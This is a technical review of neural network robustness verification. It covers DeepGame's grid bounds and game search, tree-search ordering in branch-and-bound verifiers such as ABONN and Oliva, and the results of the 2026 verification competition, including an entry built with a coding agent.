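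The two-neuron network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) satisfies the property f ≤ 1 at the origin. We measure L-infinity distance from the origin and treat each input as a feature. If only x1 changes, f is 2·x1 for positive x1, so the property fails as soon as x1 exceeds 0.5. If only x2 changes, f is |x2|, which never exceeds 1 on the square [−1, 1]². Changing both inputs doesn't produce a closer violation than changing x1 alone. The safe radius is therefore 0.5, while the feature robustness is more than 1, the radius of the square.

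### From a ball to a grid

The grid consists of all points that differ from the original input by a whole number of steps of size τ in each coordinate. Let R be the true safe radius and R_grid the distance to the nearest counterexample on the grid. R can't be larger than R_grid, because a counterexample on the grid is a real counterexample. The theorem by Wu and colleagues limits how much smaller it can be:

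R_grid − h ≤ R ≤ R_grid,

where h is half the diagonal of a grid cell. Under L-infinity, h is τ/2. Under L2, it is ½·√n·τ for n inputs. The theorem requires the classification margin at every grid point to be at least h times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two scores being compared. Both constants count because one score may fall while the other rises.

The proof is short for a network with one output, a property f ≤ c and the L-infinity distance. Suppose a counterexample x lies closer to the original input than R_grid − τ/2. Rounding each coordinate of x to the nearest grid value gives a grid point within τ/2 of x. This grid point is closer to the original input than R_grid, so it satisfies the property. By the margin condition, f is at most c − K·τ/2 there. Moving from the grid point to x raises f by at most K·τ/2, so f(x) is at most c and x isn't a counterexample.

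On the two-neuron network with K = 2 and τ = 0.2, the condition requires f to be at most 0.8:

| Distance of grid points from the origin | Largest f among them | Property f ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | holds |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | holds |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | holds, with just enough margin |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | fails, for example at (0.6, 0) |

The violation at (0.6, 0) gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the radius. By the theorem, subtracting τ/2 = 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is the true radius.

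The proof uses the margin condition only at grid points closer than R_grid, but Wu and colleagues require it at every grid point in the region, which is too strict. The point (0.4, 0.6) is at distance 0.6 and has f = 1, so its margin is zero and their condition fails. The condition also fails in almost any other region that contains a counterexample, because some grid points lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers little more than regions with no counterexample.

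The weaker condition is enough, but it can also fail to hold. With τ = 0.1, the nearest violation on the grid is still at distance 0.6, and subtracting τ/2 would give a false lower bound of 0.55, because the grid point (0.5, 0) satisfies the property with no margin. For a valid bound, a verifier can count outwards only as far as the margins are large enough. Here that is distance 0.4, so the lower bound is 0.45. The bounds of 0.45 and 0.6 are further apart than those from the coarser grid, but they converge as τ shrinks.

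A single run of the network also gives a lower bound. Since f is 0 at the origin, it can't exceed 1 within a distance of 1/K. With K = 2, this proves a radius of 0.5, so the grid adds nothing. The grid becomes useful when K is too large. With K = 4, the product of the layer norms, a single run proves a radius of only 0.25, whereas a grid with τ = 0.04 places the radius between 0.46 and 0.52.

### When the players cooperate and when they compete

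The game starts at the original image. On each turn, a feature player chooses a feature, and a pixel player then raises or lowers one value in that feature by τ. Play stops when the label changes or the image leaves the region. The result is the distance between the final image and the original, which the pixel player always tries to minimise.

For the safe radius, the feature player also tries to minimise the distance to a counterexample. The nearest counterexample may lie in any combination of features, so a feature player who tried to increase the distance would make the image look safer than it is. Every pixel belongs to some feature, so together the players can reach every grid point. The smallest distance they can find is therefore exactly R_grid.

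For feature robustness, the feature player tries to maximise the distance, because the question is whether some choice of feature can prevent a violation. On the two-neuron network, this player can choose x2 on every turn, which stops the pixel player from ever reaching one.

Wu and colleagues claim that the value of this competitive game equals the grid version of feature robustness, but the two are defined differently. Feature robustness allows the attacker to make a change of any size within a feature before the next feature is chosen. In the game, the feature player can switch features after every step. Suppose a property fails as soon as either of two inputs reaches 0.4, with τ = 0.2 and distance measured by L1. Under the definition of feature robustness, the attacker raises one input to 0.4, so the value is 0.4. In the game, the feature player switches to the other input after the first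 step, so the pixel player has to raise both inputs to 0.2 before raising one of them to 0.4, and the value is 0.6. They argue in the proof that the order of the steps doesn't matter, which is true only when the players cooperate.

Wu and colleagues also mention a simpler version, in which the feature player chooses a feature once and the attacker stays within it. The photograph of the cat illustrates this version, and they report their experimental results feature by feature.

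### Searching the game tree

DeepGame can't solve the game outright because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Wu and colleagues estimate that the full game tree has roughly 1,000^20 nodes for small images and 50,000^100 for ImageNet photographs. They look for upper and lower bounds instead, using a different algorithm for each.

The upper bounds come from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeats four steps:

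1. Follow moves from the original image down to a leaf of the tree built so far.
2. Add the moves available at that leaf to the tree.
3. From each new node, play random moves until the game ends.
4. Pass the resulting distance back up the tree, updating the average and the best result at each node on the way.

In the first step, each move gets the weight

d/(average distance) + √(2·ln N/n),

where d is the radius of the region, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the number of visits to the node it starts from. The search then picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose d is 1, one move has an average distance of 0.5 after ten tries, and another has an average of 0.8 after two. Their weights are about 2.7 and 2.8. The second move is slightly more likely, despite its worse results, because the search has hardly explored it.

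MCTS can stop at any time, and the distance to any counterexample it has found is a valid upper bound on the safe radius. The bound can only improve with more time. It reaches R_grid once the search has covered the whole tree, which never happens in practice.

Wu and colleagues claim that early results are also valid upper bounds in the competitive game, but random moves can choose worse features than the feature player would. Suppose the search on the two-neuron network has expanded only the first turn. From the point (0, 0.2), a random continuation might choose x1 three times and reach a violation at (0.6, 0.2). This suggests an upper bound of 0.6 on the feature robustness, although a feature player who kept choosing x2 would be safe everywhere in the square. The simpler version of the game avoids this problem if each random continuation stays within one feature.

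DeepGame computes lower bounds on the safe radius with A*, a shortest-path algorithm that always expands the leaf of its search tree with the lowest estimate. The estimate is the distance covered so far plus a minimum for the distance still to go. That minimum is the current margin divided by the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, a distance within which the label can't change. If the estimates are never too high, the first counterexample that A* selects is the nearest one on the grid.

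The lower bound on the remaining distance is correct, but adding it to the distance already covered can overestimate the total. On the two-neuron network, f is 0.4 at (0, 0.4), so the remaining distance is at least (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the estimated total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. But the next moves can lead to (0.6, 0.4), which violates the property and is only 0.6 from the origin under L-infinity. Distances add up under L1, as long as no move is undone, but not under L-infinity or L2. Most of the experiments on convergence use L2.

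If A* stops early, Wu and colleagues take their lower bound from the depth to which it has explored every node, which is safer than relying on the estimates. Under L2, however, nodes at the same depth can be at different distances from the original image, although they say the distances are equal. Two steps on the same pixel cover 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels covers only about 1.41·τ, so the bound has to use the shorter distance. The bound also applies only to grid points until the verifier has subtracted h.

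For lower bounds on feature robustness, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that a sensible opponent would never allow. Suppose it has shown that a counterexample in the grass needs five changed pixels. If it then finds one in the sky that needs three, it can stop searching the sky, because the feature player would do better to choose the grass. In the simpler version of the game, the result for a fully searched feature is a lower bound for the grid, because the feature player can always choose that feature. A partly searched feature gives no lower bound, because the unsearched part may contain a closer counterexample.

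### How far apart the bounds remained

For an MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84 on the safe radius in L2 distance. The upper bound is more than 200 times the lower bound. Each round of MCTS typically took minutes, while rounds of A* took from minutes to hours as the tree grew.

The grid theorem suggests why the lower bound is so small. Half the diagonal of a grid cell for an MNIST image is ½·√784 = 14 steps. If the search has checked every image up to m single-pixel steps away, the nearest counterexample on the grid is at least √(m + 1) steps away, and the proven radius is 14 steps less than this. But where the margin condition holds, a single run on the original image already proves a radius of at least 14 steps. The tree would have to be 784 levels deep to improve on that, and there are already about 1.2 million different images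 two steps away and 640 million three steps away. Wu and colleagues describe the image of the 4 as absolutely safe within 0.012, but this follows only if τ is small enough for the value of K.

The bounds on feature robustness came closer together, partly because each feature has fewer pixels than the whole image. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten features, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 in three rounds. Wu and colleagues give the lower bound as 0.48 in one place and 0.56 in another. In three of the ten features, altering a single colour value could change the label.

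For a German speed-limit sign, changing one pixel was enough to change the classification in five of the ten features. Wu and colleagues conclude that at least one other feature is robust because MCTS found no counterexample in it. MCTS only samples the possible moves, so its failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence of robustness, just as a failed attack is.

They also increased the number of features that the search could change in the MNIST image from two to ten, while keeping the budget fixed at 10 rounds of MCTS and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as the number of features grew.

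### SafeCV, DeepTRE and DeepVideo

DeepGame grew out of SafeCV, a tool for testing networks whose weights the tester doesn't know, introduced in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017). SafeCV finds distinctive points with SIFT and places a bell-shaped probability distribution around each one. Larger points influence a wider area, and stronger points count for more. SafeCV is therefore more likely to pick pixels that matter to human vision, although the network may not rely on them.

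SafeCV already used a two-player game and MCTS. Its second player could cooperate, compete or act at random, but in the implementation it cooperated. In the experiments, it set the chosen pixels to their highest or lowest value instead of changing them by small steps. Wicker and colleagues allowed one minute per image on the standard benchmarks and report finding adversarial examples for some large networks in less than a second. SafeCV provides only upper bounds in practice, because it can guarantee safety only if the search finishes.

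Wu and colleagues later tested the winner of a traffic-light recognition contest, which had an accuracy above 90%. Each image had 37,632 input values, and changing an average of 4.85 of them altered the network's classification. From a set of 1,000 images, they then took the 500 that the network did not classify as green. MCTS made the network classify all 500 as green, with an average of 3.23 changes per image. These results don't depend on a Lipschitz constant.

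DeepTRE, also called L0-TRE, is a related method by Ruan, Wu and others for the L0 distance. The grid theorem doesn't cover L0, where changing a pixel by 0.001 counts as much as turning it from black to white, so a point between two grid points is never close to either. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepTRE repeatedly improves lower and upper bounds on the average safe radius over a set of test images. The computation needed for lower bounds under L0 grows quickly with the number of pixels changed. Testing every change to one pixel of an MNIST image takes about 200,000 runs of the network, and every change to two pixels takes about 20 billion.

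The table compares the tools as attacks, on correctly classified images from the first 1,000 in each test set:

| Tool | Pixels changed, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.1 | 4.1 s | 2.9 | 5.1 s |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 7.1 | 17.1 s | 3.5 | 15.6 s |
| DeepTRE | 10.9 | 0.2 s | 2.6 | 0.3 s |
| SafeCV | 28.0 | 12.4 s | 9.2 | 26.3 s |

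DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on MNIST, while DeepTRE changed the fewest on CIFAR-10 and was also about 20 times faster there. For this comparison, DeepGame used A* with deliberately inflated estimates, which help it find counterexamples sooner but mean that it no longer guarantees a lower bound.

Wu and Kwiatkowska's DeepVideo (2020) applies the cooperative game to networks that classify videos. It measures changes in optical flow, which records how the picture moves from one frame to the next. One player chooses a flow and the other changes values within it. A gradient-based search finds the upper bounds and A* finds the lower bounds, so DeepVideo no longer uses MCTS.

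### Is the game more than an order of search?

When the players cooperate, they act as one player who makes each decision in two stages. Any division of the image into features leads to the same value, R_grid. The safe-radius game is therefore a shortest-path search on a grid, and the features can only affect which moves the search tries first. Grouping pixels into features can help a sampling method such as MCTS, which then chooses among ten features before it chooses a pixel, but it can't reduce the number of grid points a proof has to cover.

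The comparison of attacks does not clearly show that the game itself helps. SafeCV uses the same cooperative game as DeepGame but changes three to five times as many pixels. The two tools differ in their features, step sizes and search algorithms, any of which could explain the difference. An informative test would run the same algorithm on the same grid with and without features.

The case for treating feature robustness as a game is stronger, because its value is a maximum over minimums. In the simpler version, the maximum is only over a short list of features. A verifier can fix all pixels outside one feature, compute the safe radius for the pixels inside it, repeat this for the other features and take the largest result. Any of the methods described so far can do this, and DeepGO's experiments on groups of eight pixels nearly did. A game is necessary only if the feature can change after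 every move, and it is hard to think of a real attacker bound by that rule.

Wu and colleagues see DeepGame's main advantage as that it improves both bounds as it runs, needs only a valid K and the ability to run the network, and works with any kind of layer that has a Lipschitz constant. They contrast this with CROWN, which gives one lower bound and doesn't refine it. These advantages are real, but they come from the grid and the Lipschitz constant rather than the game. Later verifiers that combine CROWN's bounds with branch and bound can also refine their answers, without having to cover a grid over hundreds of pixels.

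### Tree search inside branch and bound

MCTS may be more useful in a tree whose nodes are subproblems instead of images. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which subproblem a branch-and-bound verifier should split next. The tool, ABONN, has no second player and no random continuations. It computes a sound bound for every subproblem, so a poor choice slows the search but can't produce a false proof.

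The baseline in their tests splits subproblems in the order in which they arise, finishing each level of the tree before the next. ABONN instead looks for the subproblem most likely to contain a counterexample. Every unsettled subproblem gets the score

λ·(depth/number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ)·(p/p_min),

where p is the lower bound on the margin, which is negative, and p_min is the lowest such bound. A deeper subproblem has fewer relaxed ReLUs, so a bound that still fails to prove safety is more likely to indicate a real violation. A more negative bound is also more suspicious. Each parent takes the higher score of its two children, and ABONN adds a bonus for branches that it has rarely visited.

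Fukuda and colleagues set λ to ½. On a network with 4,852 ReLUs, each extra level of depth then adds only about 0.0001 to the score, so the bound p determines almost every comparison.

They tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The table shows how many each tool solved:

| Network | Problems | Plain branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
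| MNIST, 512 ReLUs | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 1,024 ReLUs | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

ABONN's gain on CIFAR-10 is large, but it solved slightly fewer MNIST problems than the baseline. Fukuda and colleagues report a maximum CIFAR-10 speedup of 24.7 times in their abstract but describe speedups of around 20 to 80 times in their results. The comparison with plain branch and bound is more reliable than the one with α,β-CROWN, because ABONN and plain branch and bound use the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs. The tests ran on an eight-core processor, which puts the GPU-based α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

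Most of the improvement comes from problems with a counterexample, because to prove that a property holds, the verifier has to settle every subproblem, whatever the order. If the choice of ReLU depends only on the subproblem, the finished tree is also the same in any order. Fukuda and colleagues saw some faster proofs on the deep CIFAR-10 network, however. They attribute these to an interaction with the rule for choosing ReLUs but have not yet investigated it.

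*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score without MCTS. Its tool, Oliva, has a greedy version that always splits the subproblem with the highest score. Another version uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices at first and fewer as the search goes on. Of 690 problems, plain branch and bound solved 276, α,β-CROWN 307 and NeuralSAT 343. The annealing version of Oliva solved 510 and the greedy version 539. The greedy version uses neither MCTS nor randomness, so neither is necessary for a large gain.

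Zhang and colleagues also varied λ on 25 problems for one network. The average speedup of the greedy version over plain branch and bound was 4.7 with λ = ½ and at least 3.4 for every value they tried between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the score depends only on depth, so the verifier keeps splitting the deepest unsettled subproblem, as in ordinary depth-first search. On these problems, therefore, much of the gain came from no longer working through the tree level by level.

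Zhang and colleagues compared the annealing version of Oliva with ABONN on 34 problems with counterexamples. On the harder ones, Oliva often found a counterexample where ABONN failed. But they ran Oliva several times with different random choices, and ABONN, which is deterministic, only once. On one problem, they let ABONN continue beyond the time limit, and it still found no counterexample.

Changing the order can also slow the search. Zhang and colleagues argue that Oliva causes no significant loss of performance, and its median speedup over plain branch and bound was about 2.2, but on one MNIST problem the greedy version took about 50 times as long. If a counterexample lies in a shallow part of the tree, a search that goes deep into the wrong branch reaches it late.

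A verifier can also look for counterexamples with an attack before it starts splitting the problem. NeuralSAT ran a random attack first in these tests but solved only 70 of the 173 problems on the base CIFAR-10 network, compared with 154 for greedy Oliva. Ordering the subproblems therefore seems to help a verifier find counterexamples that a simple attack misses. Comparing Oliva with a strong gradient attack that uses many restarts would be a harder test.

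ACT, which came tenth in the 2026 competition, uses both MCTS and stochastic optimisation to search, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. Its developers, Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, also worked on ABONN and Oliva. ACT can process many subproblems in parallel on a GPU, which probably makes their order matter less, because a verifier that bounds thousands at once doesn't have to choose between the most promising ones.

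## Which families are complete, and which ones scale?

The table compares the families by what they guarantee and how much computation they need. Exhaustive search and the bound-based methods have several rows because their variants differ.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | Networks accepted | What drives the cost | What remains if it stops early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (Reluplex, mixed-integer programs) | Complete | Exact arithmetic | Piecewise linear, such as ReLU networks | Unstable ReLUs | A bound on the output from a mixed-integer program, no verdict from Reluplex |
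| Grid search (DLV) | Covers the region between grid points only under an assumption | Minimal steps | Most layer types | Inputs or neurons varied, step size | Any counterexample found |
| Linear bounds alone (CROWN, α-CROWN) | Sound but incomplete | Exact arithmetic | Any whose functions lines can enclose | Neurons and layers | A valid but looser bound from α-CROWN |
| Bounds with input splitting (ReluVal) | Complete up to an error | Exact arithmetic | Any with interval bounds | Inputs varied | A bound for the whole set, and proofs for parts of it |
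| Bounds with neuron splitting (β-CROWN) | Complete for ReLU networks | Exact arithmetic, best possible multipliers | As for linear bounds alone | Unstable ReLUs | A bound for the whole set, and proofs for parts of it |
| Lipschitz optimisation (DeepGO) | Complete up to an error | A valid Lipschitz constant K | Any with a Lipschitz constant | Inputs varied, K | A lower and an upper bound |
| Games (DeepGame) | Places the safe radius within half the diagonal of a grid cell | A valid K and large enough margins | Any with a Lipschitz constant | Inputs varied, K | An upper bound on the radius, and usually a far smaller lower bound |

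The plain "complete" entries in the first row and for β-CROWN apply only to piecewise linear networks. So α,β-CROWN is complete for an ACAS Xu network but not for a vision transformer with softmax functions, although it accepts both.

ReluVal and DeepGO give a weaker guarantee because they may not decide a property whose limit equals the true maximum. If K is too small, DeepGO can also return a false range without warning the user.

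DeepGame instead computes a lower and an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample. These bounds determine whether a property holds at a chosen radius only if that radius doesn't lie between them.

All these guarantees assume unlimited time. With a limit of 100 seconds, a complete verifier may return "unknown", as an incomplete one can. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

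### Rules of the 2026 competition

The annual competition provides the broadest comparison, because the organisers run all the tools themselves. Ladner and colleagues define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. A benchmark enters this track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it.

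Each team chooses one of three rented machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, one has 32 cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and one has 8 cores and an older GPU with 16 GB. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the 32-core machine and the other three on the 64-core machine.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Speed doesn't matter as long as the tool finishes within the time limit. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100 and any tool with negative points gets zero. They add up the benchmark scores, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

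| Tool | Score | Instances solved | "Holds" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
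| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

The four leading tools all combine bounds with splitting. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, including every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. It also got full marks in the extended track, which has 245 instances across six less popular benchmarks.

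A verifier's score can differ from what its number of solved instances suggests. The safeNLP benchmark, which tests small sentence classifiers, contains 1,080 instances, almost a third of the total. Each is worth less than 0.1 points, while each of the 18 VGG-16 instances is worth 5.6. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP instances but scored zero on the benchmark because of penalties for wrong answers.

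### An entry written by a coding agent

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winning score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope optimisation with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on the GPU. Wehbe and Bak describe only the solver as "maybe new".

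More than half of the 65-point gap between the two leading tools comes from a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck 22. On the TinyImageNet benchmark, Vibecheck solved 178 instances to α,β-CROWN's 177.

This result suggests that a small team can now quickly assemble published verification techniques into a competitive tool, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can invent new techniques. Fifteen of the 24 benchmarks have names dated between 2022 and 2024, so the team had plenty of public material to test against during development. Bak also had long experience with verifiers, including nnenum, and we can't tell how much the result depended on his guidance.

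### How far simpler methods get

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool by Konstantin Kaulen, first runs a gradient attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits a problem, yet it solved 46% of all instances on a machine without a GPU.

Splitting seems to matter mainly for proofs. SuperSimple's attack found nearly as many counterexamples as the full search of α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182), but SuperSimple produced far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Part of this gap arises because SuperSimple solved nothing on eight of the benchmarks. On the other 16, it still produced only about a third as many proofs as α,β-CROWN, which had 1,607.

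On some benchmarks, the choice of instances exaggerates the benefit of splitting. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that basic CROWN could verify, and SuperSimple proved none of the remaining ones robust. On a malware-classification benchmark without this filter, it solved 149 of 150 instances. Kaulen intends SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

SobolBox offers some evidence on how global optimisation scales, although it uses no Lipschitz constant and its "holds" answers aren't proofs. It solved every instance on two benchmarks, one with two inputs and one with four, and 84% on ACAS Xu, which has five. All but one of its 204 "holds" answers came from benchmarks with at most five inputs. On a benchmark with 792 inputs, it solved only 8 of 72 instances, all by finding counterexamples. This fits the expectation that searching the input space works well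 only when few inputs vary, but SobolBox's design and settings may also have contributed.

ACT draws on the tree-search methods of ABONN and Oliva, but it didn't outperform α,β-CROWN as they had in earlier tests. On CIFAR-100, ACT solved 49 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 160. Both tools had a GPU in this comparison, whereas the earlier tests used only CPUs. ACT also differs from its predecessors in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search order.

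ACT's best result was on the vision transformers, where it returned "holds" for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This result needs an independent check because the organisers can penalise a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. The proposers had already removed most of the images for which an attack finds one.

### Comparing 2025 with 2026

α,β-CROWN won in both years. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 in 2025 and solved 2,575 instances. The competition ranked seven tools that year, and the regular track had 16 benchmarks.

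| Tool | Share of the possible score, 2025 | Share of the possible score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 98% | 98% |
| NeuralSAT | 89% | 72% |
| PyRAT | 77% | 76% |
| CORA | 62% | 44% |
| NNV | 50% | 48% |
| nnenum | 46% | 20% |
| SobolBox | 37% | 19% |

A tool's share can fall without the tool getting worse. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, yet its share fell by 17 percentage points. If the listing is correct, the drop must come from the benchmarks, the rules and the other entrants. A strong new tool lowers the other tools' scores on a benchmark by raising the best result. A tool's hardware can also change, as when PyRAT moved from the machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

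The rule for accepting counterexamples also affects the scores. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, with no numerical tolerance and with a tolerance of one millionth. The choice changed NeuralSAT's score from 1,430 to 1,360 and swapped the ranks of NNV and nnenum. The 2026 rule differs from both. Both reports suggest that future competitions could include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

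Results on ACAS Xu show long-term progress better, because the ten properties are the original ones from 2017. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for one of them. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN usually took less than three seconds. Faster hardware explains part of this, but a speedup of more than a thousandfold must also reflect better algorithms.

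### What the competition can't settle

Teams that entered a tool also proposed 13 of the 24 benchmarks in 2026, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. This doesn't seem to explain α,β-CROWN's victory, because Vibecheck scored 646 points on those seven and α,β-CROWN scored 644. But the teams may still prefer problems that their general approach can handle, which would make verification as a whole look more successful than it is.

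Proposers also choose the time limits. The limits in a benchmark are meant to total at most six hours, though two benchmarks exceed this. The average limit ranges from 20 seconds per instance on safeNLP to 20 minutes on VGG-16. A method that gives very tight bounds after several hours, such as some semidefinite relaxations, would score nothing.

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) contrasts developers, who can prepare for the benchmarks, with users who run a verifier on its default settings. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and choosing them well takes expertise and computing time. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, so its score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

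Using equal-cost machines doesn't remove every hardware advantage. König notes that a many-core CPU can work on a separate problem on each core, while a GPU-based verifier uses the whole GPU for one problem. The competition limits the time for each instance, and its organisers list a mode for processing many instances together as a future improvement. A user with thousands of images to check might therefore find CPU-based verifiers more competitive than they appear from the scores.

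The score also gives a correct "holds" answer the same 10 points whether or not a complete proof backs it. NNV and n2v can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives guarantees only with a certain probability, and SobolBox gives no proofs.

Neither DeepGO nor DeepGame entered the competition in 2025 or 2026. Their developers compared DeepGO with exact methods and DeepGame with attacks. Those comparisons don't show how either would perform against CROWN and its successors. Only six of the 24 benchmarks in 2026 have six or fewer inputs in every instance, so DeepGO would probably struggle with most of the others. ACAS Xu would be a good test for it if someone could supply a valid K that is tight enough.

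### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

VGG-16 is the largest network in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Vibecheck proved 16, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The perturbations ranged from changing one pixel to changing the whole image. These results are much stronger than DLV's verdicts on the same network in 2016, because they cover every point of the perturbation set. But Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes, so we can't tell how much robustness the proofs establish. GeoRobust handled larger classifiers, but its "verified" results are not proofs.

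The table compares VGG-16 with some smaller networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller (lsnc) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 36 | 1 |
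| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 163 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The controller network has only 275 parameters, but most tools failed on it. The properties to be verified cover large regions of possible states rather than a small neighbourhood of one input. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and the next best tool solved nine.

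The vision transformers are hard for a different reason. Attention layers are difficult to bound, even though each pixel can change by only 1/255. The benchmark also excludes images that simple bounds could verify, so the table makes transformers look harder relative to VGG-16 than they would on a random sample.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, and all the solved instances were counterexamples. Many values in these networks can only be −1 or 1, because the networks use a sign function that jumps between the two. This jump means that the sign function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so DeepGO and DeepGame don't apply to these networks.

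The Relusplitter benchmark is designed to test the effect of unstable ReLUs directly. It makes some of a network's stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes, so the same property becomes harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120 instances, some of which used the original networks, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

The number of inputs can also be a misleading measure of scale. Images in the MetaRoom benchmark have 5,376 input values, but they change through tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved that 93 of the 100 classifications don't change and found counterexamples for six. Proofs for such small movements don't guarantee that classifications would stay the same as a robot moves around a room.

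### Where complete verification runs out of time

The winner failed to solve 209 instances in the regular track, about nine in ten of them from five image-classification benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, Challenging Certified Training, draws on a much larger test that Kaulen ran before the competition.

He trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which combines an attack-based loss with an interval loss. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out.

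| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

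Even an overall timeout rate of 5% can determine which network looks more robust. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy. But if all the images that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%, so the verifier can't rule out that the wide network is more robust.

These queries also take a lot of computing time, and the timeouts alone used almost 35 days without giving an answer. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because a better network is of limited use if proving that it is better takes too long.

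Verification timed out on fewer images for the networks trained for radius 8/255 than for those trained for 2/255, so a larger radius doesn't necessarily cause more timeouts. A likely explanation is that training for a larger radius tightens the network's bounds but makes its ordinary accuracy much lower. Fewer images are then classified correctly, which leaves fewer hard cases.

For the competition, Kaulen selected ten images per network. α,β-CROWN had previously finished four of them within 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. Of the resulting 60 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Twenty-one instances remained unsolved by any tool. Because the sample was deliberately difficult, these results are weak evidence of the success rate on ordinary test images.

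### Different verifiers solve different problems

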